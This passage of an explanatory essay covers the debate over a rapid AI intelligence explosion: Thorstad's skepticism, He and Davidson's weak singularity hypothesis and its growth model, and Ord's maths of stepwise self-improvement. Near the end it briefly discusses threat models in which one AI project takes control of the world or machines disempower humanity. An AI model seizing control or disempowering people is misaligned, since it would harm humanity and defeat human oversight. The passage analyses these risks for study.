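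He and Davidson distinguished a strong singularity hypothesis, which resembles Thorstad's, from a weak one. They argued that the weak version, which claims less about how fast and how far AI would improve, is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. They also gave evidence from machine learning that strong growth is plausible, and a mathematical model of when to expect it.

The model's parameter *γ* describes how the number of AI researchers rises with effective computing power, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Its default value is 1, so doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A reader objected that the model used the same value of another parameter, *β*, for AI and human researchers.

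The same reader doubted that *γ* could be 1, because a thousand copies of one AI would share the same ideas and blind spots, whereas a thousand people would disagree productively. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, an imaginary engineer who is one of the best at a leading laboratory. A company that hires more people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original, and the copies could retrain and develop new ideas. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory".

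The value of *γ* could decide the outcome. In the equation above, it would multiply *λ*, so an explosion would require *γλ* to exceed *β*. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, a *γ* of 1 gives an explosion, while a *γ* of 0.5 gives growth slower than exponential. Kirk-Giannini's reply is persuasive about the quality of the copies, but it doesn't measure how much very many of them would duplicate one another's work.

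Thorstad complained to Haimes that people were using the word "weak" to back away from their earlier claims, and that they cited nobody for the new definition. He is right that the weak hypothesis differs from the 2012 definition and needs its own defence. But Chalmers's 2010 article and Muehlhauser's 2012 reply to Karnofsky both contained versions of it, so the idea is not new. It could also be true even if it were a retreat.

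Other philosophers have reached a similar position. According to the abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

### Ord on growth in steps

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined the mathematics and reached a conclusion partly favourable to Thorstad. Most models treat self-improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish one improvement before it can use it to make the next. If a system's ability grows continuously at a rate equal to the square of its current level, starting from 1, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the system can improve only once per unit, its ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but it never becomes infinite.

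Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. He proved that ability can become infinite by a fixed date only under two conditions:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

Rounds of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, as in the speed explosion, meet the first condition because their total never exceeds four years. If the rounds instead take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, the condition fails because their total grows without limit, and even enormous gains in each round cannot produce infinite ability by any date.

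Ord thinks generation times will probably stop shrinking at some point. A new way of making chips can take decades, and a better method of training a model can take months. An AI may be able to rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects such changes to run out quickly if the model stays the same. He finds it quite plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over the research, settle into very fast exponential growth once generation times stopped shrinking, and level off near some ceiling.

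This supports Thorstad's doubts about hyperbolic growth, but it also weakens what he can infer from them. He told Haimes that growth faster than exponential typically meant hyperbolic growth, whereas Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. For example, ability that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after would be accelerating dangerously without ever becoming infinite.

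Ord also showed that measurements from a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, since returns might change later. Thorstad made the same objection to Chalmers's example of Turing. The objection also applies to Thorstad's own figures for drugs, crops and chips, and to METR's finding in 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR's finding does count against any expectation that diminishing returns would already be slowing AI down. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether they are getting shorter.

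### What doubt about an explosion would change

Thorstad thinks that a slower takeoff would weaken the case for catastrophe in three ways. A single project would find it harder to take control of the world, because rivals would have time to respond. People who predict catastrophe would have to explain how less powerful machines could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. And if the danger were far off, today's safety research might not apply to the systems that eventually caused it, so later generations might be better placed to address the danger.

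In 2025 Thorstad extended the argument to what philosophers call the time of perils. On this view, the risk of human extinction is high now but will fall enormously if people survive the next century or so, which makes reducing it today extremely valuable. He told Haimes that the most popular reason for expecting this fall, that a very intelligent AI would protect humanity, also relies on the singularity hypothesis. He also criticised *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own research, because he thought the work behind the story was not good enough to support it. He plans to bring these criticisms together in a book, *Beyond Longtermism*.

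Thorstad's point about rivals has held up so far, since several companies remain close in capability. His point about distant threats looks weaker than it did in 2024, because AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and the systems that now speed up AI research are large neural networks of the kind that safety researchers already study.
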